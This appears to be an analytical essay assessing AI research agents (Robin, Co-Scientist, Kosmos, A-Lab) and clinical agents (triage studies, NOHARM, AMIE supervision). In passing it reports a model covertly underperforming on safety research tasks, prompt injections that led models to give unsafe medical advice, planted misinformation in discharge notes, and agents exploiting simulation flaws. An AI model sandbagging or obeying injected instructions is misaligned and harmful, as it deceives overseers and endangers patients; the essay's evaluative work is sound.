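People carried out all the experiments for Robin and Co-Scientist. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this but describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven", which is slightly too strong. Robin outlines experiments without the exact steps that a technician needs. It suggested feeding the retinal cells labeled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. They also decided how many of the ranked drugs to test. These are ordinary laboratory decisions, but they affect the result.

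Co-Scientist's best-documented test was a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in a dish. In a harder version, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

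The KIRA6 result is weaker than "one worked" implies. The usual measure of potency is the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower number means a more potent drug. That concentration was 10 nanomolar for one leukemia cell line and 180 for a control line without leukemia, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasize. But for the other three leukemia lines it was 144, 870 and 1,750. In two of the four leukemia lines, a dose that stopped the cancer cells would have harmed the control cells first. KIRA6 might still help patients whose cancer resembles the sensitive line, but that is a much narrower claim than saying it treats the disease in general.

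Binimetinib, the most potent of the first five drugs, shows how little cell-line tests can establish. It had already had limited effect on its own in a trial with patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, but cell lines can't show whether that would work. Comparing Co-Scientist's suggestions with drugs that oncologists had picked unaided would help show how much of the success was due to the agent.

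Co-Scientist did well on two other problems. For liver fibrosis (scarring), experts selected three of its hypotheses about drug targets, and drugs against two of those targets reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from human cells. In the other test, microbiologists asked it how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between bacterial species, a question they had already answered but not published. Within two days, its top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA travels in particles that can use tails from different viruses, and so enters more kinds of bacteria. This is impressive, although the microbiologists had already done part of the work by finding a question that had a good answer.

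### Analyzing and interpreting the data

After the retinal cells were exposed to the drugs, a machine measured how brightly each cell glowed, which indicated how many beads it had digested. Someone then had to separate the signals of single living cells from those of debris, clumps or dead cells. Two competent scientists may do this differently. Robin's analysis agent, Finch, also does it differently from one run to the next, so Robin can launch ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. Finch still depends heavily on experts to write its instructions.

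In the second round, Finch found that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold. A human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase in the same experiment. Both results favor the drug, but one estimate is more than four times the other. The only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human subtracted background light. That background was minimal, so the gap remains largely unexplained. A consensus of ten runs would not necessarily reveal such a problem, since all ten could make the same mistake. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, and an update by Rodriques and colleagues reports further tests in human retinal stem cells. No one has yet shown that the idea works in patients with macular degeneration.

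Kosmos does much more analysis before anyone looks at the results. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks that read papers or analyze data, then stores summaries in a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and in an average run Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final reports links to a paper or an analysis.

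To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to verify each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The experts supported 79.4% of them. The percentages for each type of statement imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
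| Interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

Only 19 statements were interpretive, so the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The low figure is still believable, because the evaluators noticed that Kosmos made claims that were too strong and tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

One of Kosmos's successes contains an example of an unsupported conclusion. Cooling protects mouse brains from injury, and Kosmos was given measurements of the chemicals in cooled and uncooled brains. It reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data, that cooled cells recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates of the largest chemical changes were almost identical to theirs. But Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making new building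 blocks, which the data could not support because they recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast cells were producing it. The calculation was sound, and only someone who understood the experiment would have seen the mistake.

Collaborating scientists estimated that one long Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months. That estimate excludes the time needed to check the work. A report typically contains three or four findings with 25 claims each, and at the measured accuracy about five claims in every finding would be wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Scientists have to prepare the data carefully, because Kosmos reached different results when they processed the same kind of data differently. They also cannot redirect it during a run.

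### What A-Lab made

A dispute that began in 2023 shows what can happen when software also runs the laboratory and decides whether an experiment has succeeded. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made inorganic powders that computer models had predicted would be stable. Its software chose a recipe, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray machine examined the product. If the software judged that too little of the target had formed, it tried another recipe. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

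A-Lab's findings depended on the X-ray step. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks determined by the arrangement of its atoms. To identify a powder, a chemist adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, and A-Lab's software did this automatically.

A group of outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, reviewed the patterns and concluded in a 2024 paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits were poor enough that a trained person would have rejected them. The more interesting objection was that the computer models assumed different metal atoms would take up separate positions in a regular arrangement. In real crystals, similar metals often share the same positions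 at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered compounds. An ordered version should usually produce extra peaks, and without them there is no reason to think A-Lab had made something new. The critics thought disorder explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a human could analyze the patterns better, but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defense of the robots, which had mixed and heated powders for 17 days, but it does not support the claim of novelty. *Sustainability-informed materials design* (2026) still cites the paper under its original title, which referred to "novel materials". *Nature* has since issued an author correction, and *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a title that refers only to "inorganic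 materials".

Running physical experiments did not protect A-Lab from error, because the same system ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Autonomous Research Agents* that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it has made. A mistaken success is also harder to recover from than a mistaken failure, because the software tries again after a failure but moves on to the next target after a success.

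### Running a whole project

Newer agents can attempt an entire study. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about controlling the personality traits an LLM displays, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the LLM, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

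The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did almost all the engineering unaided, although most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. They failed because of poor judgment. The agent studying personality traits had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours, when the first gave some positive results. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

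The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback did not help much. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. Both finished with more than half of their LLM budget unspent. They did not hide or misrepresent results, but one human reviewer found the writing so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

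Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions, so they might have been more lenient with a human author. But the scores were far too low for acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Blind review would also have had problems, because a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the one that is accepted.

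The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested hedged too much, whereas Kosmos overstated its claims, so a reader cannot discount every agent's claims by the same amount. Cautious writing also did not mean careful research. Both of the agents that hedged gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after small tests, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

### Why mathematics has gone better

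Ding and colleagues observe that the clearest successes of LLM-based research come from pairing a system that proposes answers with a program that checks them. Many of their examples are from mathematics. In FunSearch, an LLM proposes programs, and other software runs each one to see whether it is any good. This method has produced mathematical advances. It works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, a computer may need a very long time to find two large numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number, but it can check a proposed pair instantly by multiplying them.

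Long proofs take more work to check, but a computer can check them if someone writes them in a formal language. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects every invalid proof, whether the proof came from a professor or from an LLM that guessed a thousand times. Developers can also use the program's results to train an LLM to write better proofs.

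A proof assistant does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the result matters. An ordinary written proof lacks even the checks that a proof assistant provides. Emami and colleagues describe a computer scientist who wrote up a theorem with Gemini 3 Pro and had to correct a false assumption in one step of the proof. Without an expert, the same process might have produced a misleading paper.

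No program can check in this way that ripasudil slows blindness. Software can rerun Finch's analysis and confirm that the 7.5-fold figure follows from the data and the chosen boundaries. But only further observations can show whether the boundaries were right, whether digesting beads resembles digesting real waste, and whether cells in a dish behave like those in an elderly person's eye.

Some empirical work can be tested quickly. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at tasks such as making a small language model train faster, where a program can score every attempt. The agent can try thousands of variations and keep what works. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster than others. They argue that in other fields, hypotheses will cost almost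 nothing to produce while experiments stay expensive, so a backlog of hypotheses will build up awaiting laboratory tests.

Simulations can weed out bad ideas, but an agent may find a solution that exploits a flaw in the simulation and works only there. Old medical records can suggest that a drug helps, but the patients who took it may have differed in other ways from those who did not. A new drug can take a decade to go from promising molecule to approved treatment. Ripasudil could move faster because doctors in Japan already use it in the eye, but researchers would still have to give it to people with macular degeneration and wait to see whether they keep more of their sight than those who don't get it.

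## How an agent's mistakes arise and reach patients

A clinical agent's mistake can reach a patient the same day, whereas a mistaken claim about ripasudil may do no harm for years while scientists test it. Agents make errors of commission, such as prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to, and errors of omission, such as not ordering a test the patient needs. Omissions are usually harder to find, because a doctor reading the agent's plan sees only what the agent included.

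### Where the errors come from

Many errors begin with missing information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 60 written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models' prose answers were acceptable 84.7% of the time when the cases included measurements such as vital signs or blood results, but 72.6% of the time when they contained only symptoms and history. A doctor would ask for the missing information, and the models sometimes did too, since 37% of their answers included a question for the patient.

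An LLM can also make up missing information. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites *MIRAGE* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models may confidently describe images they were never given. In a hospital, such a description could read like any other radiology finding, and someone would have to look for the scan to discover that there wasn't one.

The clearest example of an omitted warning comes from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 test of the chatbot by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. The chatbot can display a crisis message to a user who may be suicidal. In one case, the user had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 runs when the user described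 only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 runs when the description also included laboratory values and vital signs. The added data should have made no difference, because blood results do not make a suicidal person safer.

In the same test, ChatGPT Health usually underestimated how urgently a 36-year-old with asthma needed care. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which in this situation can mean that the lungs are beginning to fail. In 13 of 16 runs, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Its explanations often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

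Models may also give too much weight to what a patient wants or believes. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended going ahead with precautions. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a milder version by adding a remark that played down the symptoms. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), such remarks markedly shifted the advice toward less urgent care. In borderline cases, the share of shifted answers rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Still, 96% of all answers to the borderline cases stayed within the range that physicians had accepted, which makes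 the shift less alarming.

False information in the input is a more serious weakness. Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted fabricated medical claims in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts for a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the 20 models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% in discharge notes. Larger models tended to resist better, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. An honest mistake in an old discharge note could pass into a new treatment plan in the same way. Deliberate attacks succeed even more often. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, planted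 instructions led three commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations.

An agent that can write orders may turn any of these mistakes into an entry in the patient's record. For example, MIRA ordered an injected blood thinner with no stop date in a sandbox. If an order is in a real record, a pharmacist, a nurse or another agent may take it as a decision a doctor has already made.

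| Cause | Kind of error | What a reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Usually omission | A question that nobody asked |
| Invented finding | Commission | The original scan, result or conversation |
| Omitted test or warning | Omission | An independent view of what the case requires |
| Wrong urgency | Omission if too low, commission if too high | The measurements and how fast they are changing |
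| Agreement with the patient | Usually commission | A judgment formed apart from the patient's wishes |
| False or manipulated input | Usually commission | A source outside the record |
| Wrong entry in the record | Either | A check of every field, including empty ones |

A reviewer who checks can easily disprove an invented scan. An omitted test is probably the easiest error to miss, because the rest of the plan may be correct and nothing on the page shows that the test is missing. False input is nearly as hard to catch, since the record a reviewer would normally check against is itself wrong. The agent's stated confidence does not help reviewers find these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated a psychiatric emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety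 research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some tasks without saying so, which means that someone relying on a model for expert work may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best one available.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurement. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (taking it could severely harm the patient) to 9 (omitting it could severely harm the patient). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Software then compared each model's written plan with the list, and its judgments matched physicians' judgments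 about as well as physicians matched one another.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, reproduce the results for each system from the July 2026 version of the paper. These are some of them:

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
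| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every model also performed worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in taking these figures to mean that the best general chatbot gives potentially dangerous health advice almost one time in ten. The cases were difficult ones that a doctor had chosen to send to a specialist, and most questions to a chatbot are probably easier. A severe error also harms someone only if people follow the plan as written, without adding to it. The grading was strict, so an action that a model implied but didn't state could count as an omission, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. However, members of the public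 are less able than doctors to notice what an answer leaves out.

Newer models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher rate than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.8%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5. With only 100 underlying cases, though, such small differences may be due to chance. The July results do not cover models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

The four clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, did better than the general models. In a *Nature Medicine* study, the general models did better. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare conversations and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The tests score different things, and a product may also behave differently from the version its maker supplies for automated testing. When Wu and colleagues typed some of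 the cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower than in automated tests in every comparison they could make. A hospital should therefore test the product its doctors will use.

Telling a general model to be complete improved its score, as one would expect if most severe errors are omissions. But completeness also costs money, which NOHARM leaves out because its raters considered only medical harm to the patient. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may have been useful, but others would be errors of commission, leading to false alarms and further procedures.

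Other studies have found rates in the same broad range, although their definitions differ too much for an average to mean anything:

- Physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe, in research that *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites.
- Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports safety gaps in 17% of the summaries that Google's personal health agent wrote.
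- In a test of 20 models on prepared clinical instructions, brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

The last result is encouraging because a reminder costs almost nothing, but most of the harmful choices remained.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

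The best-known figure about health chatbots, that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 answers about just two conditions in Ramaswamy and colleagues' data. Of the 33 answers that underrated the emergency, 28 were about the asthma case and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In all 128 runs on stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department. It therefore recognized emergencies with unmistakable signs and had trouble with one that was still developing. It also recommended at least a doctor's visit in 65% of the answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

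ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, which required a single letter from A to D, the models underrated the urgency of the two emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the rewritten cases but required a letter, it was 21%.

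The 50% figure does not show that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, because every one of those "misses" was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to classify as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the answers also told the patient to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. That is a reasonable first reply in a conversation, but the test stopped before the patient could respond. The answer key is also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed 15 of the hardest answers chose an urgency within the official range for only six. The asthma error is still worth taking seriously.

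### Why small error rates add up

A chatbot gives one answer, whereas an agent such as MIRA takes many steps, and each can go wrong. If every step is 99% reliable and the steps are independent, the chance that twenty of them all succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About 18 patients in 100 would have at least one error. At 95% reliability per step, only 36 in 100 would escape one.

MIRA's prescriptions provide real numbers for this calculation. The physician who audited 468 drug orders for 56 patients found 26 wrong doses or routes. If these were in 26 different orders, about 94.4% of orders had no such error. Patients had a little over eight orders each on average, so if the errors were independent, about 38% of patients would have had at least one.

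In practice, each step builds on those before it, so mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that fails to ask about a drug allergy may then choose an antibiotic, check the dose and write the order, all correctly for a patient without the allergy. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, 100 patients with 20 steps each would have 20 errors on average. Scattered at random, the errors would affect about 18 patients, most of them only once. In the extreme case of clustering, all 20 would fall on one patient, whose record would look consistent because every entry rested on the same false premise. Fewer patients would be harmed, but the one remaining case would be much worse and harder to spot.

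Later steps can also correct earlier errors. A blood test may contradict the agent's first guess, and a good agent would then revise its plan. Developers can also add checks. If a check after each step caught and fixed 80% of errors, the reliability of a step would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and the chance of finishing all twenty steps without an uncorrected error would rise from 82% to 96%. A single review at the end that caught and fixed 80% of the faulty cases would also raise that chance to 96%, but the patient might already have taken the drug.

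The benefit of a check depends on which errors it can catch. If a model reviewing its own work overlooks most of what it overlooked the first time, it might catch only 20% of errors, and the chance of success would rise only to 85%. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved a plan more when reviewing another model's work than its own, by 2.6 percentage points on their combined score. But more reviewers do not always help. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when several models have to reach a consensus, they can suppress a correct minority view. A simple rule that compares each new prescription with the allergy list might be more useful than another opinion from an LLM.

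### One model in many hospitals

Doctors make mistakes for many reasons. One is tired, another trained before a guideline changed, and a third has never seen the disease. Their errors therefore vary, and a patient who gets a second opinion has a fair chance of finding a doctor who would not make the same mistake.

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses. In NOHARM, a model's results on different versions of a case were strongly correlated (between 0.5 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical results on every version). A model that mishandles one patient with a particular problem will probably mishandle the next such patient too, even at another hospital.

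If 500 hospitals each see one patient like the man or woman with asthma this month, and doctors miss one such case in ten, about 50 patients will be told to wait. If all 500 hospitals rely on a model that nearly always makes this error, nearly all 500 patients will be told to wait. The model might still do less harm overall if it handles other diseases better than the doctors do. But the patients it fails cannot get help by going to another hospital that uses it, and no single hospital will see enough cases to notice a pattern.

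Buying from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' prose test, none of the six models, which came from three companies, sent the asthma patient directly to the emergency department when the message contained no measurements. The reviewing physician thought that was defensible. But if it was an error, a second opinion from a competitor's model would not have caught it.

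A developer who finds a shared error can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. But an update can also introduce a new error everywhere at once, so hospitals need to pool their reports of mistakes and test each new version before switching to it.

### Compared with the care people actually get

A 9% rate of potential severe harm would be unacceptable if the alternative were perfect care, but Wu and colleagues point out that human diagnostic errors and omissions already cause substantial illness and death, and that waiting for a specialist is dangerous too. In their study, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

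Doing nothing is a low standard, however, because a patient waiting for a specialist still has a primary care doctor. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than with only conventional references, and leading models alone scored higher than physicians who had AI help. GPT-5.4 had potential for severe harm in 9.8% of cases, so a model can make dangerous omissions quite often and still improve a doctor's plan. The study compared people and models on a combined score for good and bad recommendations, so it does not give a rate of severe errors by doctors to compare with that 9.8%.

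The comparison was also done on paper, so the physicians could not examine the patient, call a colleague or change the plan a week later, which are some of the ways doctors ordinarily catch mistakes. A fair test would follow real patients, with and without the agent, and count missed diagnoses, harmful treatments and delays in both groups. Handler reports that few studies of AI systems for patients track whether they reduce missed diagnoses or improve health over time. The agent's effect may also differ from place to place. An agent that makes a serious omission in one case out of ten could improve care for someone who would otherwise wait three months for a specialist, but worsen it for someone who could see one tomorrow.

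## How clinicians review an agent's work

Most plans for clinical agents rely on a clinician to catch errors before they reach the patient. How many she catches depends on when she reviews the work, what she sees of it, what she can change and how much time she has. Improving one of these often worsens another. For example, a doctor who watches an agent's whole conversation with a patient can stop it immediately, but she cannot see another patient in the meantime.

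*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Boston clinic in which a physician watched every chat between a patient and Google's AMIE. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), which interviews the patient and leaves a doctor to review the case later. The second paper also describes Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, whose oversight arrangement falls between these two.

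| | AMIE in Boston | Mo | g-AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clinician looks | During the chat | Within 15 minutes of each reply | After the interview, before the patient gets any advice |
| What the clinician sees | The patient's screen | Each reply, then the whole transcript | The transcript, a structured note and a draft message |
| What the clinician can change | Can stop the chat, and correct errors afterwards | Can edit replies or take over | Can edit the note and message, or ask for a follow-up consultation |
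| Clinician's time | The whole chat and a debrief | A check of every reply and a written summary | About 60% of a full text consultation |

In all three, a clinician reviews the agent's advice before anyone acts on it, whereas Utah plans to switch to reviewing prescription renewals after they are issued.

### Live supervision in Boston

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, summarized it so the patient could correct it, and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

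Each patient shared their screen over a video call with one of seven internal medicine physicians, who kept their own cameras and microphones off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
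- The patient asked to end it.

As soon as the chat ended, the physician spoke with the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. This debrief made it easier to decide whether to interrupt, because a physician with a minor doubt could let the chat continue and raise the matter a few minutes later.

The physicians did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they commented to three patients. One physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The error did no harm in a conversation, but an agent that also managed medicines might have told the patient to stop a blood thinner before an operation that was already over. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Live supervision had a clear advantage in that case because the patient was still there to answer. A doctor who read the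 transcript that evening would have had to notice that something was unclear and then phone the patient.

Every chat required a physician's full attention. The physicians also had to help some patients log in and share their screens, and every patient still had an appointment with a different doctor, so the arrangement used more of doctors' time than an ordinary visit. That is reasonable for a first trial with real patients, but it cannot relieve a shortage of doctors. Mo's reviewers do not have to watch continuously, but someone must be free to rate each reply within 15 minutes, so the number of available clinicians still limits the number of conversations.

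The doctors who received the transcripts provided a much less reliable check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned about their appointments, they reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Research staff had to email the documents because AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, and some doctors found it inefficient to prepare for the same patient twice. When a resident was seeing the patient, the transcript went to them and not to the senior doctor responsible for the plan. Doctors who did read the material found it helpful in 75% of cases. Better software would probably get more of them to read it, but a hospital that relies on this kind of review has to leave time for it in the schedule.

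### What 100 patients can show

Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis of AMIE's diagnoses. Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists used the patient's chart to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three entries in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56%). The 90% figure is a fair measure when a doctor will go through the list with the patient, but 56% would be more relevant for an agent that had to act on its best guess.

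Even the 90% may be a little high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. Most of those clinicians had probably seen AMIE's list before deciding, and if it influenced them, their diagnoses would match it more often. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases than in test-confirmed cases, although the difference could be due to chance.

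The absence of safety stops is encouraging, but it provides little information about rare harm. If a fraction *p* of chats would require a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

If one chat in 100 were dangerous, a trial of this size would still have a 37% chance of including none. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance would be 90%. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero stops in 100 chats rules out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. The Boston practice has about 40,000 patients, so if each had one such chat a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 40 dangerous chats a year.

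The researchers also switched models halfway through the trial, after 50 encounters, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. For either model alone, the results rule out only rates above about 6%.

These calculations apply only to patients like those in the trial. Clinic staff had already determined that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, and the participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Two people with an excluded problem still started a chat, because the reason on file for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would also see such patients. Because nobody in the trial needed to go to an emergency department, it could not test whether AMIE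 would send patients there when they did, the decision ChatGPT Health got wrong in the asthma case.

The trial was a single-arm study, meaning that every patient used AMIE. Without a comparison group of patients who went straight to their appointments, the researchers could not tell whether AMIE made a missed or delayed diagnosis more or less likely. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them behave better, for example by discouraging them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. The number of stops depends on what the supervisors noticed, so if AMIE failed to ask an important question and the physician did not think of it either, the chat would count as safe.

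### Reviewing a finished interview

g-AMIE is designed to save the doctor's time by separating the interview from the advice. One agent, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, conducts the conversation. It takes a full history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to decide between them. Then it reads a summary back to the patient for correction and explains that a physician will review the conversation. It may not give individualized medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation (such as a drug, a test or a change in lifestyle) tailored to the patient.

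A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it, because worried patients press for advice and LLMs tend to give it even when instructed not to. If the agent finds individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not provide a diagnosis.

After the conversation, another agent writes a SOAP note, a format doctors have used for decades. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes the sections in that order so that it sets out the facts before interpreting them. It then drafts a message to the patient.

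The doctor reviews all this on a screen that Google designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit every part of the note and the message, then either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. The physicians asked for the transcript so they could check the note against what the patient said. The transcript helps her catch an invented symptom, but it helps much less when g-AMIE never asked a question, because she cannot put that question to the patient from the screen.

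To test the system, actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

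g-AMIE avoided individualized advice in 90.0% of its consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the doctors (71.7%). Its lapses were mild, and the raters did not consider any of them definite medical advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The boundary is also hard to draw. Only one person rated each consultation, and when three people had labeled earlier conversations, they agreed on just 80% of the turns. The doctors' low score is no reflection on their skill, since giving advice is normally their job.

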